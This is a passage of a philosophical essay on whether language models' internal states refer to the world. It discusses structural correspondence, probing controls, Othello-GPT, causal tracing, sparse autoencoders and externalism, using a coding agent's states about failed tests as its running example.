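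These comparisons between text and images don't show what the common cause is. People choose what to photograph and how to sort the images, and they write the captions. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that what vision and language models share reflects distinctions in human judgements. The models might therefore match because both learned how people divide up the world, although those divisions presumably depend partly on how the world is.

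### Matching without paired examples

The neighbour scores depend on knowing which caption belongs to which picture. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) explains how researchers can match two sets of vectors without this information, using methods from machine translation. A program receives vectors for English and German words but no dictionary. One network transforms the English vectors, and another is trained to distinguish the results from real German vectors. The first is trained until the second can no longer distinguish them. If the two languages' words form similar enough structures, the transformation puts "dog" close to "Hund". This is the four-city puzzle without the names, but thousands of words leave far fewer wrong assignments that fit well.

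Li and colleagues applied these techniques to vision and language models in 2023 and, Søgaard reports, aligned them with very little supervision. Other researchers have since matched images and words without any paired examples. Koepke and colleagues say that those experiments used restricted datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and that the results do not scale to realistic data. Matching without paired examples shows that, in favourable cases, two structures contain enough information to identify corresponding items, but it does not show that either model uses the correspondence.

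### Whether the model uses the match

Williams thinks this last point is decisive. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids. He argues that a correspondence gives internal states their content only if the system exploits it. This means that the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and its success at some task must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world.

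Williams illustrates the condition about processing with an example from Nicholas Shea. A person's neurons might differ slightly in colour, and the differences might match something in her surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. A language model's output, however, does sometimes depend on relations between its vectors. In an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, a model read that the capital of France is Paris and had to name the capital of Poland. Certain layers added a vector that changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and the same vector could change "China" to "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of how such models work.

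The condition about success is hard to apply to a model that only reads and writes text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. The match between the model's vectors and the real capitals explains its success only if the task is to name capitals, or if the model uses the real capitals as a step towards predicting text.

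Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at the model's training. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he concludes that human feedback can add the task of producing true answers. Structural correspondence began as an alternative to history, but on his account the model's history still determines what counts as success. His account also has the same problem as the argument about human feedback, because judges who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw".

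A model whose only task is to produce probable text might still use a map of the real world. For instance, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. Or it could rely entirely on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the relations among a model's vectors to fit either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. The test needs cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja".

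Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023. When they pushed a model's internal states away from a city's correct coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing the match between internal states and text statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true. Their two models had only been pretrained, and on Williams's account such models should be judged by how probable their answers are. Williams therefore regards the question as open.

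He does not discuss coding agents, but his difficulty is smaller for them. Suppose an agent keeps track of which files in a program depend on which others and uses this to decide what to change. Whether the program runs afterwards depends on the actual files, not on what people usually write about such programs. But structure helps less with the auditor's question, because a state that is either active or inactive has almost no structure and could match any fact with two possible values. Something else must make it about failed tests, such as how the agent came to have it and what the agent uses it for.

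### What the evidence separates

Søgaard sorts the philosophical debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. The table describes his positions and what he thinks would count against each.

| Position | Held by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
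| Language models have only syntax, the patterns in which word forms follow each other | Searle; Bender and Koller | The model has a broad internal structure that relates concepts in recognisable ways |
| They have inferential semantics but not reference | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy | That structure matches other representations of the world, and the match explains the model's success |
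| They also have reference, through structural correspondence | Søgaard in earlier work | The model's words refer although no such structure explains it |
| They also have reference, through chains of use | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Models with the same history differ in what they understand |
| They can acquire reference only through human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière | A model without such feedback has reference because of other external factors |

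The experiments on colours and places are evidence against the view that language models have only syntax. Søgaard suspects that people who hold this view really mean that the models lack reference, since models draw correct inferences about texts they have never seen and are too small to have memorised all their training data.

The evidence distinguishes less clearly between inferential role and structural correspondence. Søgaard argues that if models had learned only inferential semantics, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without using translations. But Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result in favour of conceptual role. The relations among English words might match those among German words because speakers of both languages draw similar inferences, whatever the words refer to. Matches between language models and image models are better evidence for Søgaard's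 view, because image models do not learn from inferences between sentences.

Søgaard also thinks research has shown models exploiting structural correspondences. He cites studies in which models performed better when their structure was more similar to that of knowledge bases or of models for other languages. These studies do not answer Williams, because a model that captured the statistics of text more accurately would probably also match a knowledge base better. Søgaard claims only "weak" reference, a relation between the model's words and some other representation of the world, such as a set of image vectors. This claim faces Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection that connecting a word to a picture helps only if the picture is already about something.

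Søgaard argues against relying on chains of use alone by imagining two models trained on the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to associate "door" with "slams", and the other learns to associate it with "Benny". Their training data are the same, but the first seems to understand the sentence better. This is a good argument that history is not enough for understanding, but it does not refute Mandelkern and Linzen, who claim only that a model's words can refer.

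Søgaard rejects the view that only feedback can supply reference. On that view, if a developer fine-tuned a copy of a model that was already so good that none of its weights changed, the copy would understand language and the original would not. He finds this absurd, but many externalists would accept it, as they accept Putnam's verdict on the two Oscars.

His own, sixth position combines structure with external factors. He suggests that structure more naturally fixes the meaning of colour words, while chains of use more naturally fix the meaning of proper names. Luke's case supports this division, because if structure alone fixed reference, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* gives structure another role, even where history fixes reference. A model may inherit the name "Paris" both from people who used it for the French capital and from people who used it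 for a town in Texas. The relations it has learned among words help it continue a text about one without confusing it with the other.

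## Testing a state by probing and intervention

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a coding agent's vector space that becomes active when tests fail, and claims that it represents the failure. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out how to test such claims by experiment. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use this information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Teleosemantics has similar requirements, but it derives the task from the model's history, while Harding lets the experimenter stipulate it.

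### Information

Researchers test for information with a probe. They run the model on many inputs, record the state *h* each time and label each input with the property *Z*. The probe learns from some of these pairs, and the researchers measure its average loss on the rest. This loss sets a minimum for the information in the state:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the tests failed in half of an agent's runs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the state carries at least 0.8 bits about whether the tests failed.

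This test is often too easy to pass. A model's activations preserve most of its input, so a flexible probe can compute the property from them even if the model never does. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) guard against this by giving words random labels. If a probe can learn those labels, it can memorise, and its success with the real labels is little evidence that the model computes the property. Other researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a state improves predictions beyond a simpler baseline.

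Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two limits. The floor is the score that simple features of the input reach without the model, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A false positive shows itself as a score near or below the floor. In 2024, for example, Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a classifier on nothing but short strings of words and letters from the conversations, and it reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role play designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes could not show whether the model represented them. (Spelling alone also predicted the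 locations of New York City places about as well as Gurnee and Tegmark's best probe.)

A falling probe score can also be misleading. In a statistical task where Garg could calculate both limits exactly, a change in the data lowered one score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data had become less informative. The model's states still captured most of the available information, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

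### Use and misrepresentation

Later layers may never use the information a probe finds. To test whether they do, researchers change the state so that it carries less information about the property, then check whether the model does worse at its task. Harding uses probes as a proxy for the later layers, because nobody can directly observe how those layers decode a state. The change must make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain. It must also leave probes for other properties nearly unaffected, because a single vector carries information about many things.

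A model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about number should bring both to about 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99%, it might also be doing worse, but the loss of number would not explain why, because "was" is also singular. Another sign of a false positive is that the model gets worse on sentences where number makes no difference. In both cases the intervention has probably damaged something else. A useful control is to make random changes of the same size and see whether they do as much harm.

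Negative results also need careful interpretation. One popular method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the part of the vector the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property. A nonlinear probe can still recover it, so perhaps later layers can too. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the removal.

The test for misrepresentation starts from the model's mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the state until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the state had misrepresented the word. But the change might raise that probability for any sentence. She could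 check this by making the same change in sentences with some other fault, which BERT should still classify as ungrammatical.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, because it holds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be right for someone who only wants to predict the model, but without the condition, the agent's state might simply be about both failures and harmless log lines, just as the frog's state might be about "fly or bee".

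### The Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind is on Othello-GPT, the network that learned to predict legal moves. Othello is useful here because the position of the discs can be computed from the moves but never appears in the training data. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line, so a disc can change colour many times.

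Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. They trained a network on these lists without giving it the rules or a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when they left every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, out of the training data, the network still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

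They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights had about 26%. Linear probes never got below 20% error.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. Each change altered the set of legal moves. Across 1,000 such cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

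This is strong evidence that the network uses the state. It also shows what an error in the state would do, because the network predicted moves that would have been legal if the state had been correct. Harding's test for misrepresentation also requires that correcting a state repair one of the network's own mistakes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the common worry that, because the accurate probe was nonlinear, it may have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network. The high error rate on the untrained network counts against this. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This change raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

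The two sets of labels describe the same board, but the player to move changes every turn, so a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To convert one labelling to the other, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, in a way that a linear probe cannot. The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding one vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

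Part of a board probe's accuracy is still easy to achieve. Garg set an accuracy floor using a record of which player had placed each disc and how long ago, without working out any flips. The table compares newly trained probes with this floor. A negative share means the probe did worse than the floor.

| Labels | Probe | Probe accuracy | Floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
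| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Nonlinear | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A list of who placed each disc achieves a higher accuracy than 0.74. Only the results with labels relative to the player clearly show that the network tracks flips in a form that a linear probe can read.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout by unsupervised matching with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the board features were very similar across models. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier work. Unsupervised matching reduces the suspicion that labelled examples taught the probe what to find, but it doesn't test whether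 the models use the board information.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes this research as showing that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often became readable in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then fewer squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the shortcut and the board.

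Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained their own networks on Othello, then fine-tuned them on small datasets that gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position. Their transformer scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. When they fine-tuned a network to output whole boards, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that these networks tend to group boards that allow the same moves.

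The same team trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

These results concern what a network relies on when it learns a new task, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues. But they do expose a gap in the editing experiment, which could not show whether the network ignores differences between boards that allow the same moves, because every edit changed which moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can decode several states from a network, the probe's accuracy cannot show which of them the network uses.

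### The same code with a different meaning

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) found another way to separate what a model encodes from what a probe learns. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never included the states in between. They trained a probe to predict these intermediate states, such as which way the robot faced after each command.

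If a probe accurately predicts the robot's direction, the model's activations might encode that direction, or they might record only the commands, with the probe learning what "turn left" does and computing the direction itself. Random labels do not separate these explanations well, because they follow no rules that a probe could learn.

Jin and Rinard's control leaves the programs and the model's activations unchanged but gives the commands new meanings, so that "turn left" might move the robot forward. They ran the programs under the new meanings, recorded the resulting states and trained a new probe to predict them from the old activations. If the first probe had been computing the states from a record of the commands, the new probe should learn the new meanings about as easily, since the record is the same. It did clearly worse, so the activations must contain something specific to the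 original meanings, beyond the text of the commands.

The control depends on a good choice of new meanings. If the robot started facing north and the experimenters only swapped left and right, its new direction would mirror the old one, and a probe could succeed just by exchanging east and west. The new meanings also have to be about as hard to compute as the old ones. Otherwise, the new probe might do worse only because its task was harder.

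Bender and Koller allowed that tests pairing inputs with outputs could provide partial grounding, and the example grids in Jin and Rinard's training data are much like such tests. So the experiment does not refute their claim that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone. It also does not show that the model uses the states it encodes, because the intervention changes the labels, not the model.

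### Moving the Eiffel Tower

An Othello board changes with every move, so the network has to compute the board's state from the input. The Eiffel Tower's location stays the same, and a model can supply it when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes a similar distinction for beliefs. A judgement active at a given moment would be in a network's activations, while a standing belief, like the ones people keep while asleep, would be in its weights.

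In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The method uses three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If the noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.6, that state has an effect of 0.5. Repeating the third run for every state produces a map of these effects.

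Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. They made a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by rewriting weights in one of these layers, and the change carried over to differently worded prompts.

However, the edits worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues noted that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may therefore leave it out when asked about landmarks in Rome. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found the same problem without such edits. Models they fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" generally failed when the question started from B.

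Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would normally list it among the city's sights. Meng and colleagues therefore changed something better described as a link from the name "Eiffel Tower" to the name of a city than as a belief about where the tower is.

A successful edit is also poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layers with the largest tracing effects were not generally the best ones to edit, so an edit can override a fact somewhere the model does not normally store it. Harding raises another problem. Any method that copies a state from one run into another relies on the state having represented the property correctly in the first run. The answer "Paris" in that run makes this plausible but does not guarantee it.

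### Finding features before naming them

Probing and causal tracing both start from a property or fact that the researcher already has in mind. With sparse autoencoders, the name comes last. Researchers train a small second network to rebuild a model's activation vector *x* from a large stock of directions *dᵢ*:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here *b* is a fixed vector and each *fᵢ(x)* is zero or positive. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding *x* badly and for using many directions at once, so only a few of the *fᵢ* are above zero for any given input. Each direction is a candidate "feature", which the researchers name to fit the inputs that activate it most.

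Templeton and colleagues found millions of features this way in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the evidence that one of them is about the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for phrases such as "the coloured bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and pictures of the bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to these inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked that the feature's strongest activations occurred only when the input involved this particular bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, even answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when a user asked for the most caloric food at McDonald's.

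The amplification shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength, because the researchers pushed the model far outside its normal range. Harding's test would involve turning the feature down on questions about the bridge and checking that the model did worse on those questions but not on others. The McDonald's answer would also be unsurprising if the feature were mainly a tendency to write the words "Golden Gate Bridge". The feature's responses to pictures and indirect descriptions are better evidence that it has to do with the bridge.

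In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether autoencoders find features that the model really has. Beckmann and Queloz note that features may not generalise beyond the data used to find them, and that people may misinterpret them. One feature can also split into several, or a general feature can fail to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. Heap and colleagues applied a control also used for probes and found that autoencoders produce interpretable-looking features even from networks with random weights. A sensible name is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model really has a feature. Beckmann and Queloz note that other researchers have proposed solutions to some of these problems.

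Even a genuine feature usually corresponds to a concept, and Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough to determine what the model is representing. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. A feature for failed tests might be active while an agent reads that no tests failed, or while it plans what to do if tests fail.

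### The experimenter's labels

In each of these experiments, people supplied the labels. Li and colleagues chose black and white, and Nanda and colleagues chose mine and yours. Jin and Rinard wrote both sets of meanings for the robot's commands. Even with an autoencoder, a person or another model names each feature after looking at examples. The experiments measure how well a state fits a label, but a state can fit a label that does not name the state's content.

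Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, keep the model and the measuring equipment strictly separate. If an auditor adds a classifier to interpret a model's states, they count the classifier and its interpretation as part of the equipment. Agreement with the auditor's labels may then show only "conformity to an analyst's assignment". They admit that stating the assignment openly does not answer this objection, but it lets others see how far the result depends on the assignment and try different labels.

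A good fit may also fail to extend to new combinations. In Quigley and Maynard's example, an agent in a small grid world interpreted individual symbols accurately but got a held-out combination wrong. Combining its own interpretations by the rule they had specified would have given the right result.

Trying more labels helps when they give different scores, as they did for Othello, but not when two properties always occur together in the data. For example, if a coding agent's log contains the string "FAILED" in every failed run and no others, a probe gets the same score whether the researcher labels runs by failure or by the string. Harding accepts that if no intervention can change the information about one property without also changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

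## Choosing between rival things a state could be about

Failed tests and the word "FAILED" in a log usually occur together, but not always. For example, a script may crash before it runs any tests and leave an earlier "all tests passed" message on the screen. Such cases are rare in ordinary data, but an invented example shows how much they matter in deciding which of the two a state is about.

### A constructed example: the test log

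Suppose that researchers record a coding agent's activations in 10,000 runs, each time just after the agent has read the log of its tests. The log is right about the outcome in 9,900 runs and wrong in 100. The researchers have already trained a probe on other runs in which the log was right, so its training labels favoured neither the log nor the real outcome. In 9,702 of the 9,900 runs where the two agree, the probe's answer fits both. In the other 100, it matches the real outcome 92 times and the log 8 times. Its scores are

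outcome: (9,702 + 92) / 10,000 = 97.94%

log: (9,702 + 8) / 10,000 = 97.10%

Either score would look like a success by itself. A researcher who labelled the runs only by the log would get 97.10% and might conclude that the state represents what is in the log. The two scores can't differ by more than one percentage point, because the two readings differ in only 1% of the runs. Within that 1%, however, the probe's output matches the outcome in 92% of runs and the log in 8%.

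A study of 500 runs would contain only about five such cases. If the probe were equally likely to match either reading in each of them, it would still match the outcome in four or more of the five with a probability of

(5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 19%.

Even five matches out of five would happen by chance 3% of the time. With ten cases, nine or more matches would happen by chance about 1% of the time, and 92 out of 100 would practically never happen. So building more cases of disagreement is usually better than collecting more ordinary runs.

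### Probes on real code

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran a real counterpart of this experiment in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. Two open-weight models worked on 1,231 software tasks in 22,714 runs. After each edit, the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on the code and labelled the model's activations up to the next edit with the result. They trained linear probes on these activations to tell passing versions of the code from failing ones. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.83, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen passing version above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5.

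The probe might be picking up the real condition of the code, the output of tests the agent has just run, or the difficulty of the task. Difficulty is a serious candidate because probes could also predict better than chance whether the code would pass about 25 steps later, before the agent had made the relevant edits. For one model on one benchmark, the AUC was still about 0.60 at 50 steps. Silva and colleagues conclude that agents anticipate the programs they are going to write, but a state that registered only that a task was easy would also predict success many steps ahead.

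Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separated problem difficulty from program correctness by comparing programs written for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on activations recorded before the model wrote any code predicted with an AUC of 0.891 whether its program would pass. A probe on activations recorded while the model judged the finished program scored 0.886, so access to the program had not helped. When the researchers compared only passing and failing programs for the same problem, the second probe's score fell to 0.553, because it had mostly been detecting problems on which the model tends to fail. For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored 0.772 on the same comparison, so that model's activations did carry information about the particular program.

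Some rival properties are even simpler, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt will pass. Pairs of programs that differ only in a single fault can control for both length and difficulty. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gets such pairs from mutation testing, in which a tool makes one small harmful change to a working program. It also describes a collection of 1,217 pairs made by having a language model insert the error and discarding any altered program that still passed its tests.

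Interventions need such cases too. Campos and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that controls its yes-or-no verdict on a program. They copied part of the activations from one input into another, adjusting which part until the model gave the first input's verdict on the second. They used only programs that the model had judged correctly, so "yes" always went with a correct program. The procedure therefore can't distinguish a state about the program from a state about which answer to give.

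The popular method of repeatedly removing whatever a linear probe relies on has a similar weakness. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Harding argues that this method cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content. In the constructed example, removing the information about the outcome would also remove most of the information about the log.

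### What a careful reader would conclude

In the constructed example, the agent receives only text, yet its state matches the real outcome in 92 of the runs where the log is wrong. Some other part of the text must have indicated the failure. Perhaps the log ends with "all tests passed", but an earlier line shows that the test file did not load, or that the whole run took 0.00 seconds. A careful reader would conclude that the tests had not passed. The state could therefore be about a third thing, namely what a careful reader would conclude from the text.

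Suppose these clues are present in exactly the 92 runs, and in the other 8 the text would mislead anyone. Suppose also that the careful reader is right in all 9,900 runs where the log is right. The three readings then fit the probe's answers as follows.

| Reading | Matches when the log is right (of 9,900) | Matches when the log is wrong (of 100) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real outcome | 9,702 | 92 | 97.94% |
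| The log | 9,702 | 8 | 97.10% |
| What a careful reader would conclude | 9,702 | 100 | 98.02% |

The third reading fits best, but this is a poor reason to accept it. If O is the outcome, T the text the agent has read and *h* its internal state, and the outcome affects the state only through the text, then

I(O; h) ≤ I(O; T).

The state cannot carry more information about the outcome than the text does. Since a careful reader makes the best use of the text, even a state that is about the outcome may match her conclusions more closely than it matches the outcome. Similarly, a good doctor's beliefs about measles match her patients' symptoms and test results more closely than they match actual cases, but they are still beliefs about measles.

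More runs with misleading text would not show whether a state is about the outcome or about the careful reader's conclusion. The state would be active in exactly the same cases either way, though in those runs it would be mistaken if it were about the outcome and correct if it were about the reader's conclusion.

Researchers who look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones have the same difficulty, as does anyone who fits an interpretation to a teacher's answers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that a probe for truth might instead pick up how commonly people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds coherence and likelihood. Researchers can separate some of these rivals from truth by choosing the right statements. The 2026 paper describes a probe trained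 to separate statements that people believed in a past era from statements considered false at the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for truth, so the two probes were picking up different properties.

### Near and distant referents

The outcome and the log are two points on one causal path. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a person seeing a dog. The dog reflects a pattern of light, which forms an image on the retina and causes brain activity that correlates with the dog, the light and the image. For a coding agent, the path leads from the failed test through the printed log and its tokens to the activations. The test is the distant referent, and the text is a near one.

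Researchers can rule out some near referents by changing them while keeping the distant one fixed. If a state responds the same way to test failures reported in different words, it is not about any one of those wordings, though a sceptic can still say it is about the whole list of them. Researchers can then have the agent itself delete the line containing "FAILED" from the log file and read the file again. This should change a state about the log but not one about the test's outcome. A careful reader who remembered deleting the line would not change her conclusion either.

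Williams would choose between the remaining candidates by asking what training rewarded. If developers reward an agent only when its final code passes a separate set of tests, the careful reader's conclusion helps the agent only to the extent that it matches the test results.

The developers might instead have judges read the logs and reward whatever report a careful judge would accept. The reward would then follow the careful reader's conclusion, even in the eight runs where the text misleads everyone. In principle, both kinds of training could produce the same weights. On this account, what the state is about would depend on which training was used, and nobody could find that out by examining the model.

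### Two models with the same weights

If externalism is true, the same limit applies to any method that examines only the inside of a model. Suppose people on Earth and on Twin Earth, where the stuff called "water" is XYZ, happen to write exactly the same text. The text would have to date from before either planet had the chemistry to identify its liquid, because later authors would write different formulas. Developers on each planet train a model on this text, using the same program and the same random starting weights.

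1. The text, program and starting weights are the same, so the two models end up with the same weights.
2. The same prompt therefore produces the same activations in both.
3. A method that reads only weights and activations must give the same answer for both.
4. The Earth model's state is about H2O, and its twin's is about XYZ.
5. Any answer that names one of the liquids is therefore wrong about one of the models.

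Better probes would not help, because the model does not contain the information they would need. An internalist will reject the fourth step, and so will someone who thinks a state's content is only its inferential role. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the corresponding claim about a model's words. A theory that ties the content of internal states to training would probably also support the step, since each model learned from text that people wrote about the liquid on their own planet.

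Probes can be useful despite this argument. A researcher on Earth who finds a direction that responds to mentions of water can say that it is about H2O because she knows that the lakes contain H2O, which she did not learn from the weights.

Something similar happens with ordinary software. Suppose two copies of an agent are working on different servers and read identical logs. On the first server, the tests have failed. On the second, the log is left over from an earlier version of the program, and the current version passes. The two copies have the same activations, but each has a state about the run on its own server, so the first copy's state is correct and the second's is mistaken. The auditor cannot tell from the activations which copy is mistaken, but she can look up which server each copy was using and run the tests there.

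### Three responses to externalism

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes. He discusses externalism as an objection to this proposal and suggests three ways to deal with it.

An interpreter could use facts about the environment as well as the model. Chalmers warns that it may not be obvious in advance how to specify these facts, and that some may be unknown. The two servers are an easy case, because the auditor needs only the machine, the version of the program and the time of the run. It is much harder if the content depends on how carefully judges checked answers during training, which the developers may not have recorded.

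Alternatively, the interpreter could record only narrow content, which depends on nothing outside the model. Both copies of the agent would then get the same entry, perhaps "the tests I just ran have failed". Chalmers believes that every mental state has both narrow and wide content, and that narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes.

Chalmers's remaining suggestion is a compromise in which the interpreter uses facts about the environment where she has them and fairly narrow descriptions where she does not, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks that this usually loses little explanatory power. For a language model, though, "here" is ambiguous. It has to mean the surroundings of the people who wrote the training text in the description of water, wherever the computer is, but the server on which the agent is working now in an entry about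 a test run.

### When narrow content is enough

Narrow content is enough to predict what a model will write for a given input. The Earth model and its twin will continue every prompt the same way, and the two copies of the agent will issue the same next command. To predict whether the agent will start editing the code after reading a certain log, an engineer does not need to know which server the agent is on.

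This changes when the prediction covers several steps. Suppose both copies run the tests again. The first server prints another failure, and the second prints a pass. The copies now have different inputs, so the first starts a repair and the second reports success. To predict this from the start, the engineer has to know which of the two original states was mistaken. Narrow content also cannot explain why an agent whose states match real outcomes repairs more programs than one whose states match outdated logs, because the match with real outcomes explains the difference.

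A defender of narrow content can reply that it gives all the same predictions when combined with a separate description of each server. That is true, but the engineer still needs the same outside facts. When the goal is to predict behaviour, the two approaches differ mainly in whether those facts are listed separately or included in the content. The engineer also needs the outside facts under either approach to decide whether the agent's report was true.

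### Six ways to interpret three names

Facts about the environment help determine what a state is about only if something connects the state to one part of the environment rather than another. In work published from 1977 onwards, Putnam argued that an interpretation's making what the speaker accepts true is not enough to establish this connection.

Suppose a team ran its tests on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and only Monday's run failed. The team calls the runs "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma", in that order, and accepts three sentences: "Alpha failed", "Beta passed" and "Gamma passed". There are six ways to assign the three names to the three runs.

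| Interpretation | "Alpha" | "Beta" | "Gamma" | "failed" is true of | "passed" is true of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intended) | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | Tuesday, Wednesday |
| 2 | Monday | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday | Tuesday, Wednesday |
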